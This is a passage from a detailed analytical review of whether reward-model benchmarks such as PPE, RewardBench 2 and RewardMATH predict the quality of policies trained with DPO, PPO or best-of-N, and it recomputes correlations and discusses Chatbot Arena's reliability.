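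The recomputation supports the main findings that the human part is ahead of the correctness average on both measures and that MATH is the best correctness domain. It also shows that MATH is slightly ahead of the human part, which the general statement about human preference and correctness obscures. The paper's conclusion reports a 77% correlation for PPE as a whole without naming the metric, and neither version reproduces that figure. The abstract of the 2025 ICLR paper by Frick and colleagues describes the same experiment in nearly the same words.

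These correlations are sensitive to small choices in the calculation. The paper reports average correctness to two decimals. Averaging the five domain scores directly gives slightly more precise values and raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.66, which closes more than half of the gap to the human part's correlation.

The choice of metric matters even more for MATH. With AUC instead of pairwise accuracy, MATH's correlation drops from 0.75 to 0.52, GPQA's rises from 0.15 to 0.45, and the average over the five domains is 0.63. Frick and colleagues note that AUC shows a correlation even in domains that otherwise have none, which is consistent with the GPQA result. But MATH's lead over the other domains nearly disappears, so it would be rash to conclude that math problems are especially related to voters' preferences.

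When the two parts of PPE disagreed, neither was always the better predictor. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranked second to last of the nine on the human part and second on the correctness part, and its policy gained 22 points, so the correctness part predicted better. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked third on the human part, but its policy gained nothing. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked second to last on the correctness part, but its policy came third. The human part was closer in that case, and MATH, which ranked the reward model second, was closer still.

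### How much nine reward models can show

The intervals in the table come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With nine reward models, the standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. For the correctness average, $r = 0.60$ gives $z = 0.69$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.11 to 1.49, which converts back to correlations from −0.11 to 0.90. The true correlation could therefore be absent or close to perfect. For the human part, the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

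Two correlations can differ even when their intervals overlap, particularly when both involve the same nine policies. Williams's test accounts for how strongly the two predictors correlate with each other. It gives a t-value of about 0.5 for the human part against the correctness average and about 0.4 for MATH against the human part, while a difference would need about 2.4 to be significant at the 5% level. Accuracy on MATH and accuracy on the human part correlate at 0.90 across the nine reward models, so they are nearly the same predictor and this experiment had little chance of separating them.

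The number of comparisons is a further problem. The paper's main charts cover five correctness benchmarks on five metrics and seven categories of human preference on seven metrics, which makes at least 74 correlations from the same nine policies. If no PPE score had any relation to the votes, each correlation would still have a 5% chance of being above 0.67 or below -0.67, so three or four of the 74 would be on average. Many of the metrics measure similar things, so several could easily look good together by luck. The best domain and the best metric are the top results among many, and such results tend to be weaker on new data.

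Collecting more votes would help little. Each Arena Score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so noise in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The experiment needs more reward models and repeated training runs. The team trained only one policy per reward model, so the published intervals don't include the variation between runs with different random seeds.

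The result also depends heavily on two of the nine. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), the researcher Zhilin Wang points out that the group behind PPE also trained Athene-RM-70B, and that it is unclear whether its training data came from the same distribution as the test. Four of PPE's authors are also authors of the Athene release. (Wang has a stake of a different kind, as first author of the HelpSteer2 paper that PPE cites for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the reward model with the lowest-scoring policy.)

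The two Athene reward models scored highest on the human part and produced the two best policies. Without them, the recomputed correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28 for the human part, from 0.75 to 0.58 for MATH, and from 0.60 to 0.29 for the correctness average. Removing the top two of nine models would lower most correlations because it narrows the range of scores, but the human part's correlation drops the most and ends up about equal to that of the correctness average. Among the seven reward models from other groups, there is no sign that the human part predicts better.

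### The weakest category

A reward model's score in its worst category may matter more than its average score. Frick and colleagues divided the human part into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, math, and pairs with similar responses. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that harder categories would not dominate. They then took a quantile of each reward model's six scores, varying it from the lowest score to the highest, and correlated the result with the Arena Scores. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles predicted the votes better. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80, near the low end.

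The team's explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward fits this account. It tied for third of the nine on instruction-following prompts but came second to last on coding prompts, and the policy trained with it finished last.

A recomputation that rescales over the nine reward models gives 0.71 for the average of the six categories and 0.76 for the lowest. The direction agrees with the paper, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty and may partly reflect which categories happened to predict well. Accuracy on coding prompts alone correlates at 0.79 with the Arena Scores, against 0.57 for math prompts, so any summary that gives more weight to coding will look better in this sample.

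The explanation also fits PPO better than DPO. This experiment used DPO, so the policy had no chance to search for new mistakes by the reward model. Frick and colleagues make the same point about their best-of-K metrics, which showed weaker correlations here but may be more useful where overoptimization is a greater risk.

### Higher RewardBench scores, worse policies

Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Among these reward models, those with better RewardBench results tended to produce worse policies.

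At least some of this is because the team deliberately chose high-scoring reward models. Their scores therefore differed little, and small differences near the top of a benchmark can reflect familiarity with the test more than quality. Zhilin Wang says the best RewardBench score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% by December, and estimates that label errors put the real ceiling at about 95%.

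Wang also lists ways to score well without judging quality. In the math items, the chosen and rejected responses format their final answers differently, so a reward model can pick the right one from its format alone. GPT-4 labeled several of the harder chat sets, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

RewardBench contains both checkable and subjective items, so its failure does not favor either kind of label. The negative correlation among nine strong reward models shows that a popular benchmark can stop being informative among the candidates a developer would seriously consider, but it does not mean that RewardBench ranks weak models above strong ones. PPE could also stop being informative. Wang suggests that it might not be hard to overfit to PPE by training a reward model on checked solutions to the five benchmarks used in its correctness part.

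### Removing length and formatting from the votes

A reward model that shares the voters' taste for long, heavily formatted responses can produce a policy that wins votes through style. To see how much this mattered, Frick and colleagues also calculated style-controlled Arena Scores. Style control adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(s_i - s_j + \gamma \cdot d_{ij}\big).$$

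Here $s_i$ is the score of policy $i$, $d_{ij}$ is the list of differences in length and formatting between the two responses, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to each difference. The fit estimates the scores and the weights together, so $s_i$ measures how often a policy would win if both responses had the same style.

Adjusting for length and formatting changed the scores little. The best policy's score fell from 1216 to 1209 and the starting policy's from 1178 to 1177, so the gain shrank from 38 points to 32. Length and formatting therefore accounted for about a sixth of the original gain. The top five policies kept their order, and the last three ended in a tie.

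The team reports that under style control, correlations decreased slightly for the human part and did not change for the correctness part. They suggest that correctness may therefore be the more robust measure. In the recomputation, all the correlations fall a little, from 0.71 to 0.66 for the human part, from 0.75 to 0.72 for MATH and from 0.60 to 0.58 for the correctness average. The human part loses the most, as one would expect if some of its predictive power came from a shared taste for style. But the losses differ by only two or three hundredths, which is far too small a difference to detect with nine reward models.

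Frick and colleagues did not train a policy with the rule that always prefers the longer response. This rule beats three of the nine reward models on the human part of PPE but does worse than chance on the correctness part, so the two parts make opposite predictions about a policy trained with it. Training one would have shown directly whether voters reward length after training.

### Chatbot Arena supplied the test, the training prompts and the votes

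The human part had an advantage in this experiment because its pairs and labels come from Chatbot Arena, as do 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and all the votes that measured success. A reward model that agrees with Arena users on Arena prompts would probably produce a policy that they like on such prompts.

The overlap may extend to individual prompts. Frick and colleagues kept PPE's items out of the 1,000 training prompts from MMLU-Pro and MATH, but they don't mention doing so for the 7,000 Arena prompts. The Arena training prompts and the human part both came from a pool of at most 50,000 battles. If the team sampled them independently, about a third of the Arena training prompts would also appear among the 16,038 test pairs. This would not reveal any answers to the policy, but it would make the human part unusually similar to this training run.

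The correctness part may show the same effect. MATH and MMLU-Pro are its only benchmarks that supplied training prompts, and they have the highest correlations with the votes. But together they supplied only 1,000 of the 8,000 training prompts (12.5%), so this could well be a coincidence.

Given this advantage, the more surprising result is how narrowly the human part led. MATH problems are unlike most of what Arena users ask, a program supplies the labels, and the responses come from other models. Accuracy on them still predicted the votes at least as well as the human part did. Another of Zhilin Wang's objections is that reward models selected on checkable tasks may be of little use, because a program can check those tasks directly during training. In this experiment, however, accuracy on checkable tasks also helped predict human votes, which no program can check.

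It is unknown how far the result extends beyond Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues caution that it comes from one starting policy and one training method, and that other methods, such as PPO, may place different demands on a reward model. Malik and colleagues used PPO, but they measured the outcome on standard benchmarks.

### Are Arena votes a sound measure of success?

Some objections to Arena votes matter less for this experiment than for the public leaderboard. The best-known critique is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 2 million battles. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It also found that the site showed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the makers of commercial models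 more data, and that it retired many models without notice, which can make the ratings unreliable. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer may test private versions. It puts the resulting boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the boost fades as new votes arrive. LMArena had stressed in an earlier reply that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this avoids the main issue, because a company can still choose which version to release by its score.

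A boost of 11 points would matter when the best and worst trained policies are 44 points apart. But selective reporting, unequal sampling and silent retirement can't explain Frick and colleagues' results, because they published the scores of all nine policies, paired the policies evenly and collected all the votes in the same six days.

Overfitting to the Arena is harder to dismiss. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in training from 0 to 70% lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the same gain is not certain in human votes. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, Arena prompts made up 88% of the training set, but all nine policies trained on the same prompts. Familiarity with those prompts should have helped all nine about equally, yet four gained nothing.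 The concern applies more to the reward models. If one of them had learned from Arena votes, it could score well on the human-preference part and train a policy to suit Arena voters without being a better reward model in general.

A small share of votes can also change the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulates users who vote carelessly because they have nothing to gain from voting well. When 10% of the votes were careless, two of three models moved by five places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models are at the top.

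Rankings are fragile when neighboring models have almost equal scores. In Frick and colleagues' results, the last three policies are within one point of each other, so a few votes could reorder them. That would affect a correlation between rankings but hardly change a correlation between scores. Careless votes would pull all the scores closer together without favoring any policy.

Voters could also manipulate the results deliberately. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that a few thousand hostile votes could move a model up or down the leaderboard, and includes a note from Chatbot Arena that it knows of no such attempt. The nine test policies were unlikely targets because they were anonymous and online for only six days.

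*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) raises the most basic objection, that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a response is to typical users with typical questions, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. This objection would remain even if every vote were careful and honest. Style control removes the effect of length and formatting, but a confident tone or a plausible error can still win votes. The Arena Scores show which reward models produced policies that users preferred on a first reading. A developer who needs correct code or sound medical information can't assume that the same reward models would produce the best policies for that work.

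Human votes are harder to game than the usual substitute, a language model acting as judge. Lambert notes that many developers have used preference training to achieve very large gains on automated chat tests such as AlpacaEval without comparable gains in the Arena's human votes. Automated judges are much cheaper, however, and later comparisons of reward models have relied on them. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on preference labels from three models and evaluated the resulting policies on Arena-Hard. The scores rose from 18.3 before training to 51.9, 53.8 and 55.4. All three sources of labels clearly helped, but the intervals around the final scores overlap, so the results barely distinguish the sources.

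## Which test set predicts scores on standard benchmarks?

In the results that Malik and colleagues published with RewardBench 2, the correctness part of PPE has no clear advantage over the Chatbot Arena votes in predicting scores on standard benchmarks, even though most of those benchmarks have checkable answers. When reasonably good reward models choose the best of 16 responses, the two parts of PPE predict the scores about equally well. When the same reward models train a policy with PPO, neither part predicts which reward models will produce better policies. It matters more whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models.

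### The six domains of RewardBench 2

About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, collected with their consent. The team checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations to make sure none overlapped. PPE's correctness part, by contrast, reuses public benchmarks, so any correlation with them could partly reflect shared questions.

| Domain | Prompts | The better response... | Basis for the label |
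|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors | Two language models agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then a manual check |
| Math | 183 | reaches the right answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
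| Focus | 495 | answers the question asked | The worse responses answer a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | is any of several right answers | Written and checked by hand |

RewardBench 2's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. None of its labels record which response a user preferred, so it resembles a correctness subset more than a human-preference subset. However, it isn't purely a correctness subset, because language models helped label several domains.

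### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the best-of-N experiment, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, BigBenchHard for reasoning, PopQA for factual recall, IFEval for following instructions and AlpacaEval 2 for chat. Each of 113 reward models picked a response to each prompt, and the team scored the picks.

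The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Of the six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the overall result, which the team explains by saying that spotting false statements helps with many tasks. The Math domain predicted scores especially well on GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics, and on HumanEval+, which tests coding. Focus and Ties had weaker correlations, which the team says is because none of the tests directly uses those skills. IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than the other tests, but they also correlated less with those tests.

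The experiment favored a high correlation because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality and the team deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. They had tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. With these generators, even the results on different tests stopped correlating with one another. If a developer's policy already does well on the target tests, a benchmark is therefore likely to predict less than the 0.87 suggests.

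### PPO with 17 reward models

The second experiment started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained it with PPO once for each of 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. The outcome measure was the average score on nine standard tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and the same model trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

The table lists each reward model's base model, training data, pairwise accuracy on the two parts of PPE, and results from best-of-16 and PPO. "Tulu" data are about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and "Skywork" data are 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. For reward models 10 to 12, the team flipped preference labels to produce bad reward models for comparison.

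| No. | Base model | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Human part | Correctness part | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
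| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 63.4 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 62.2 | 54.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
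| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

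Reward models 1 to 9 all come from the Tulu family, and their training data included the Tulu pairs. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues describe this as saturation, meaning that above a modest level of accuracy, a better reward model no longer produced a better policy. The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct scored highest on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16, yet their policies scored between 54.5 and 56.4, only slightly above the starting policy.

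For each reward model, the team reported the best intermediate checkpoint across various training settings. A policy that improved and then got worse would be scored at its peak, which may make the nine good reward models look more alike than they would in a single run of fixed length.

### Comparing the two parts of PPE

The figures in the table make it possible to compare PPE's two parts on the same reward models. These are the recomputed Pearson correlations.

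| Reward models included | Human part and best-of-16 | Correctness part and best-of-16 | Human part and PPO | Correctness part and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Without no. 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Without nos. 10–12 | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.29 | −0.72 |
| Nos. 1–9 only | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.44 |

For best-of-16, the human part, which is based on votes by ordinary users, predicts the mostly checkable results at least as well as the correctness part in every row. With the three deliberately bad reward models left out, the difference between 0.88 and 0.85 is far from significant (Williams's test gives a t-value of about 0.3). A tie is still surprising, because the correctness part takes prompts from MATH and IFEval, which are also two of the seven tests used to measure success. The human part had a similar advantage in the Chatbot Arena experiment.

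Among reward models 1 to 9, the human-preference part has the higher correlation, 0.90 against 0.64, but both figures depend heavily on model 9, which comes last on both parts of PPE and in best-of-16. Without it, the correlations are 0.78 and 0.11. The remaining eight models are a poor basis for preferring either test set because their correctness scores are within three points of each other.

Across the PPO results for all 17 reward models, the correlation with the trained policy's score is 0.89 for the human part of PPE and 0.78 for the correctness part, mostly because of number 12. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.36 and 0.08. Number 12's policy scored 38.0, about 16 points below the starting policy. The reward model itself scored far below chance on both parts of PPE, so it usually preferred the worse response. A developer could have rejected it using either part, but a quick look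 at a few of its choices would also have been enough.

Removing numbers 10 and 11 as well turns both correlations negative. These negative correlations depend on the three Llama-based reward models, so they don't show that accuracy on checkable answers harms PPO training. The three have the highest correctness scores, at least two points above all the others, but their policies are among the weakest. On the human part they are level with numbers 4 and 7, whose policies did well, so they lower that correlation less. Leaving them out too gives correlations for the remaining 11 reward models of 0.33 for the human part and 0.07 for the correctness part.

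For reward models 1 to 9, the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.59 to 0.73 for the human part and −0.85 to 0.32 for the correctness part, so neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The policies' scores are also close together, with only 1.2 points between the best and the worst. Reward models 4 and 7 have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training epochs (passes through the data), and presumably differ only in their random seeds, yet their policies are 0.8 points apart. If retraining with the same settings can shift the result by two-thirds of the whole range, the order of the nine policies may be largely chance.

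Even the best-of-16 results did not predict the gains from PPO, although both methods used the same starting policy and similar tests. Without reward models 10 to 12, the correlation between the two is −0.54, and among models 1 to 9 it is −0.11. A developer who chose a reward model by its best-of-16 result instead of by benchmarks would have picked number 13, whose policy gained only 0.4 points under PPO.

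### How far the two test sets can be told apart

The correlation of 0.93 between the two parts of PPE limits what any comparison between them can show. If two predictors have a correlation of $r_{12}$ with each other and the first has a correlation of $r_1$ with the outcome, the second one's correlation with the outcome must satisfy

$$r_{12}r_1 - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_1^2)} \;\le\; r_2 \;\le\; r_{12}r_1 + \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_1^2)}.$$

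Because the two parts correlate at $r_{12} = 0.93$ and the human part's PPO correlation is 0.89, the correctness part's PPO correlation had to be between 0.66 and 1.00. It would therefore have looked like a good predictor too, whatever its merits.

The deliberately bad reward models cause much of this overlap, because they do badly on both parts. Without them, the correlation between the parts is 0.63. Since the human part's correlation with best-of-16 is 0.88, the correctness part's correlation with best-of-16 could have been anywhere from 0.19 to 0.92. It was 0.85, so the overlap alone doesn't explain why the two parts predict best-of-16 almost equally well for these 14 reward models. The models are a narrow sample, because one team trained them all, on two preference datasets and with base models of a single size.

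### Reward models from the same lineage as the policy

The table includes some comparisons that nearly isolate the effect of lineage. Reward models 2, 13 and 14 share training data, learning rate and number of epochs. The one built on Tulu 8B SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4, while the two built on Llama 8B Instruct led to scores of 54.5 and 55.8. Among reward models trained only on the Tulu data, numbers 4 and 7 led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and the Llama-based number 15 led to 56.4. A good reward model of the same lineage raised the starting policy's score by about six points, so changing the reward model's base removed between half and nearly all of that gain.

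Both base models come from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on general text, and they differ only in the later training that turned it into a chat model. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) because they are complicated to combine with the policy in PPO. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about less closely related model families such as Qwen.

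A mismatch in training prompts had a smaller effect. Reward models 16 and 17 are built on Tulu 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Reward model 2, which was trained on both datasets and otherwise had the same settings as model 17, produced a policy that scored about two points higher than model 17's.

The three Llama-based models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses in best-of-16, so poor judgment of those responses can't explain their results. The problem must arise during training, when the policy's responses change. Despite its flipped labels and a RewardBench 2 score of 41.4, number 10 produced a policy as good as the best one trained with a Llama-based model. The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference policy, and the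 gap remained.

The team also found that reward models rank responses slightly higher when they come from the same model family as their own base model. The team had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen. This held when the team separated the reward models by training data. The team does not show that this small preference caused the losses under PPO.

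The experiments used only one starting policy, so they can't rule out that reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct do badly under PPO with any policy, for reasons unrelated to lineage. Training Llama 8B Instruct itself with both kinds of reward model would settle this. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better in that test.

Lineage may also matter less under DPO, where the reward model doesn't have to score outputs from a policy that changes during training. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the Llama policy gained 26 points in human votes even though its reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, came from a different family.

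The responses used to train a reward model can affect the policy separately from the reward model's base. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used to train a Qwen policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. One was trained on pairs of the policy's own responses and another on pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better response in both cases. The first produced a policy with a higher win rate (26.8% against 22.4%) and a higher score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers (0.304 against 0.280). Since both reward models had the same base, the difference must come from the training pairs. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, so this extra gain may reflect its bias toward certain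 styles.

### Copying the recipe instead of the reward model

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers who use PPO should "take the recipe" of the top-ranked reward model rather than simply download it. This means using the same data and methods to train a new reward model on a base related to their own policy. Lambert, a co-author, gave similar advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He said that a reward model for reinforcement learning should mirror the policy, but that developers can use the benchmark to pick an existing reward model for best-of-N or data filtering.

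The recipe has to exclude the base model, even though the base model strongly affects the benchmark score. Among reward models trained on both datasets, the best one built on Tulu 8B SFT averaged 68.2 on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on Llama 8B Instruct averaged 72.8. A developer who tried to maximize the benchmark score would have switched to Llama and lost most of the policy gain. The choice of data is easier to carry over. Combining the Tulu and Skywork pairs gave a higher average than either dataset alone on every base model for which the team tried all three options. Training for two epochs instead of the usual one also helped in some cases.

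The PPO results support the advice about lineage more than the idea that a top recipe is needed. Number 9 had the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine good reward models, 18 points below number 2, but the policies trained with them scored within 0.2 points of each other. Any ordinary recipe on a Tulu base was good enough for this policy and these tests. A better recipe could still help in best-of-N, where number 2 beat number 9 by almost six points.

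### Saturation in other PPO experiments

The same pattern had appeared a year earlier in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024), which trained TÜLU 2 13B, an older member of the same family, with four reward models. These were also built on TÜLU 2, with either 13 or 70 billion parameters. Two were trained only on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model, and two on a larger mixture of preference data. The overall average in the table covers 11 tests and was 56.8 before PPO. The best-of-16 column shows the gain on those tests that require longer answers.

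| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Across the four reward models, RewardBench scores rose by as much as 19 points and the best-of-16 gain nearly doubled, but the policies' average scores after PPO stayed within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Ivison and colleagues concluded that turning a better reward model into a better policy is difficult. All four reward models shared the policy's lineage, so a lineage mismatch can't explain the result.

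Shang and colleagues tested the link with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They trained with RLOO, another reinforcement learning method that has the policy write fresh responses, and measured success with a separate reward model that they treated as the ground truth. Versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much an error harms training predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but their Spearman correlations remained below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. The same ground-truth model defined both accuracy and success, so a disagreement about what counts as a good response can't explain the weak correlations.

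A different reward model can still do better despite this saturation. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that compares each response with a reference response. After PPO with the 7-billion-parameter version, a Llama 3.1 policy improved by an average of 9.0% over 20 standard benchmarks. It also outperformed a policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM by 6.7%. The reference gives POLAR information that an ordinary reward model lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but it shows that the policies still had room to improve.

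Policies with similar average scores can also differ widely on individual tasks. In the experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model led to the best GSM8K score by five points, and the one trained on the mixture led to the best AlpacaEval 2 score by almost as much. The POLAR paper reports averages of 57.8 and 57.9 for policies trained with InternLM2-Reward-7B and Skywork-Reward-8B, but the first policy scored four points higher on coding and the second more than three points higher on math.

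Ivison and colleagues got especially uneven results when they trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes. After PPO, the policy's instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 49.7, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4, and its overall average dropped slightly below that of the starting policy. With UltraFeedback, the average rose by more than five points. The Arena dataset was a third as large, which may explain some of the difference in the average, but size alone probably doesn't explain the drop in safety. The team suspects that Arena voters tend to prefer more toxic responses. PPE's human part excludes potentially harmful conversations, so it is poorly suited to detecting this weakness in a reward model.

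## Does each test set predict best on its own kind of task?

The experiments with PPE gave little sign that checkable items better predict gains on math and code, or that human votes better predict gains in open-ended chat. MATH accuracy predicted Chatbot Arena votes about as well as the human part did, and PPE's human and checkable parts predicted mostly checkable best-of-16 results about equally well. Five further studies that each look at one kind of task, three at math and code and two at open-ended requests, don't support the pattern either. A test set can match the task in both subject and label and still predict badly, and two reward models can tie on a well-matched test and then train very different policies.

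### Math: one right solution against nine wrong ones

The math items in RewardBench pair a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. People skip steps, so the correct solutions consistently have fewer of them (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025, also mentions this weakness). A reward model can therefore do well by preferring short solutions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to remove this shortcut. For each of 483 problems, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution step by step, and several models supplied nine wrong ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing scores 10%.

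Most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH, according to *AceMath* (2024), while scores on RewardBench's math items had climbed past 95%. Some of this gap comes from RewardMATH's stricter scoring, which requires a model to rank the right solution first among ten. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow two normal curves of equal width, a reward model that picks the right solution in 73% of single comparisons ranks it first among ten about 30% of the time. But 73% is far below 95%, so the stricter scoring can't explain the whole gap.

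The order of the reward models changed too. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* gives the example of Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model near the top of RewardBench. On RewardMATH, it scored below the model that came last on RewardBench.

To see which ranking was more useful, the team had the reward models pick solutions by best-of-N and measured accuracy on math tests. According to a summary of the paper by Kim and colleagues, the squared correlation with these results was above 0.8 for RewardMATH and below 0.13 for RewardBench, which means correlations of at least 0.89 and at most 0.36. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores also held up better as they chose from more solutions, while Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b soon began to choose worse ones.

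The RewardMATH result is the strongest evidence for matching the test to the task, but it also suggests that matching the subject and the kind of label is not enough. RewardBench's math items match RewardMATH on both, and they predicted almost nothing. The result also concerns selection more than training, and the team that designed the benchmark chose the outcome to be predicted. A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025), warns against designing a benchmark purely to track overoptimization, because such a benchmark can predict some other results less well.

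### Four reward models that could barely do the math

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, did compare their benchmark with trained policies. GPT-4o wrote the right and wrong responses to most of the prompts, which cover chat, safety, math and code. Answer keys and unit tests supply the labels for math and code. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt and three kinds of accuracy:

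- Easy accuracy covers the pairs where the right response has the longer or more heavily formatted style.
- Normal accuracy covers the pairs where both responses have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the pairs where the wrong response has the longer or more heavily formatted style.

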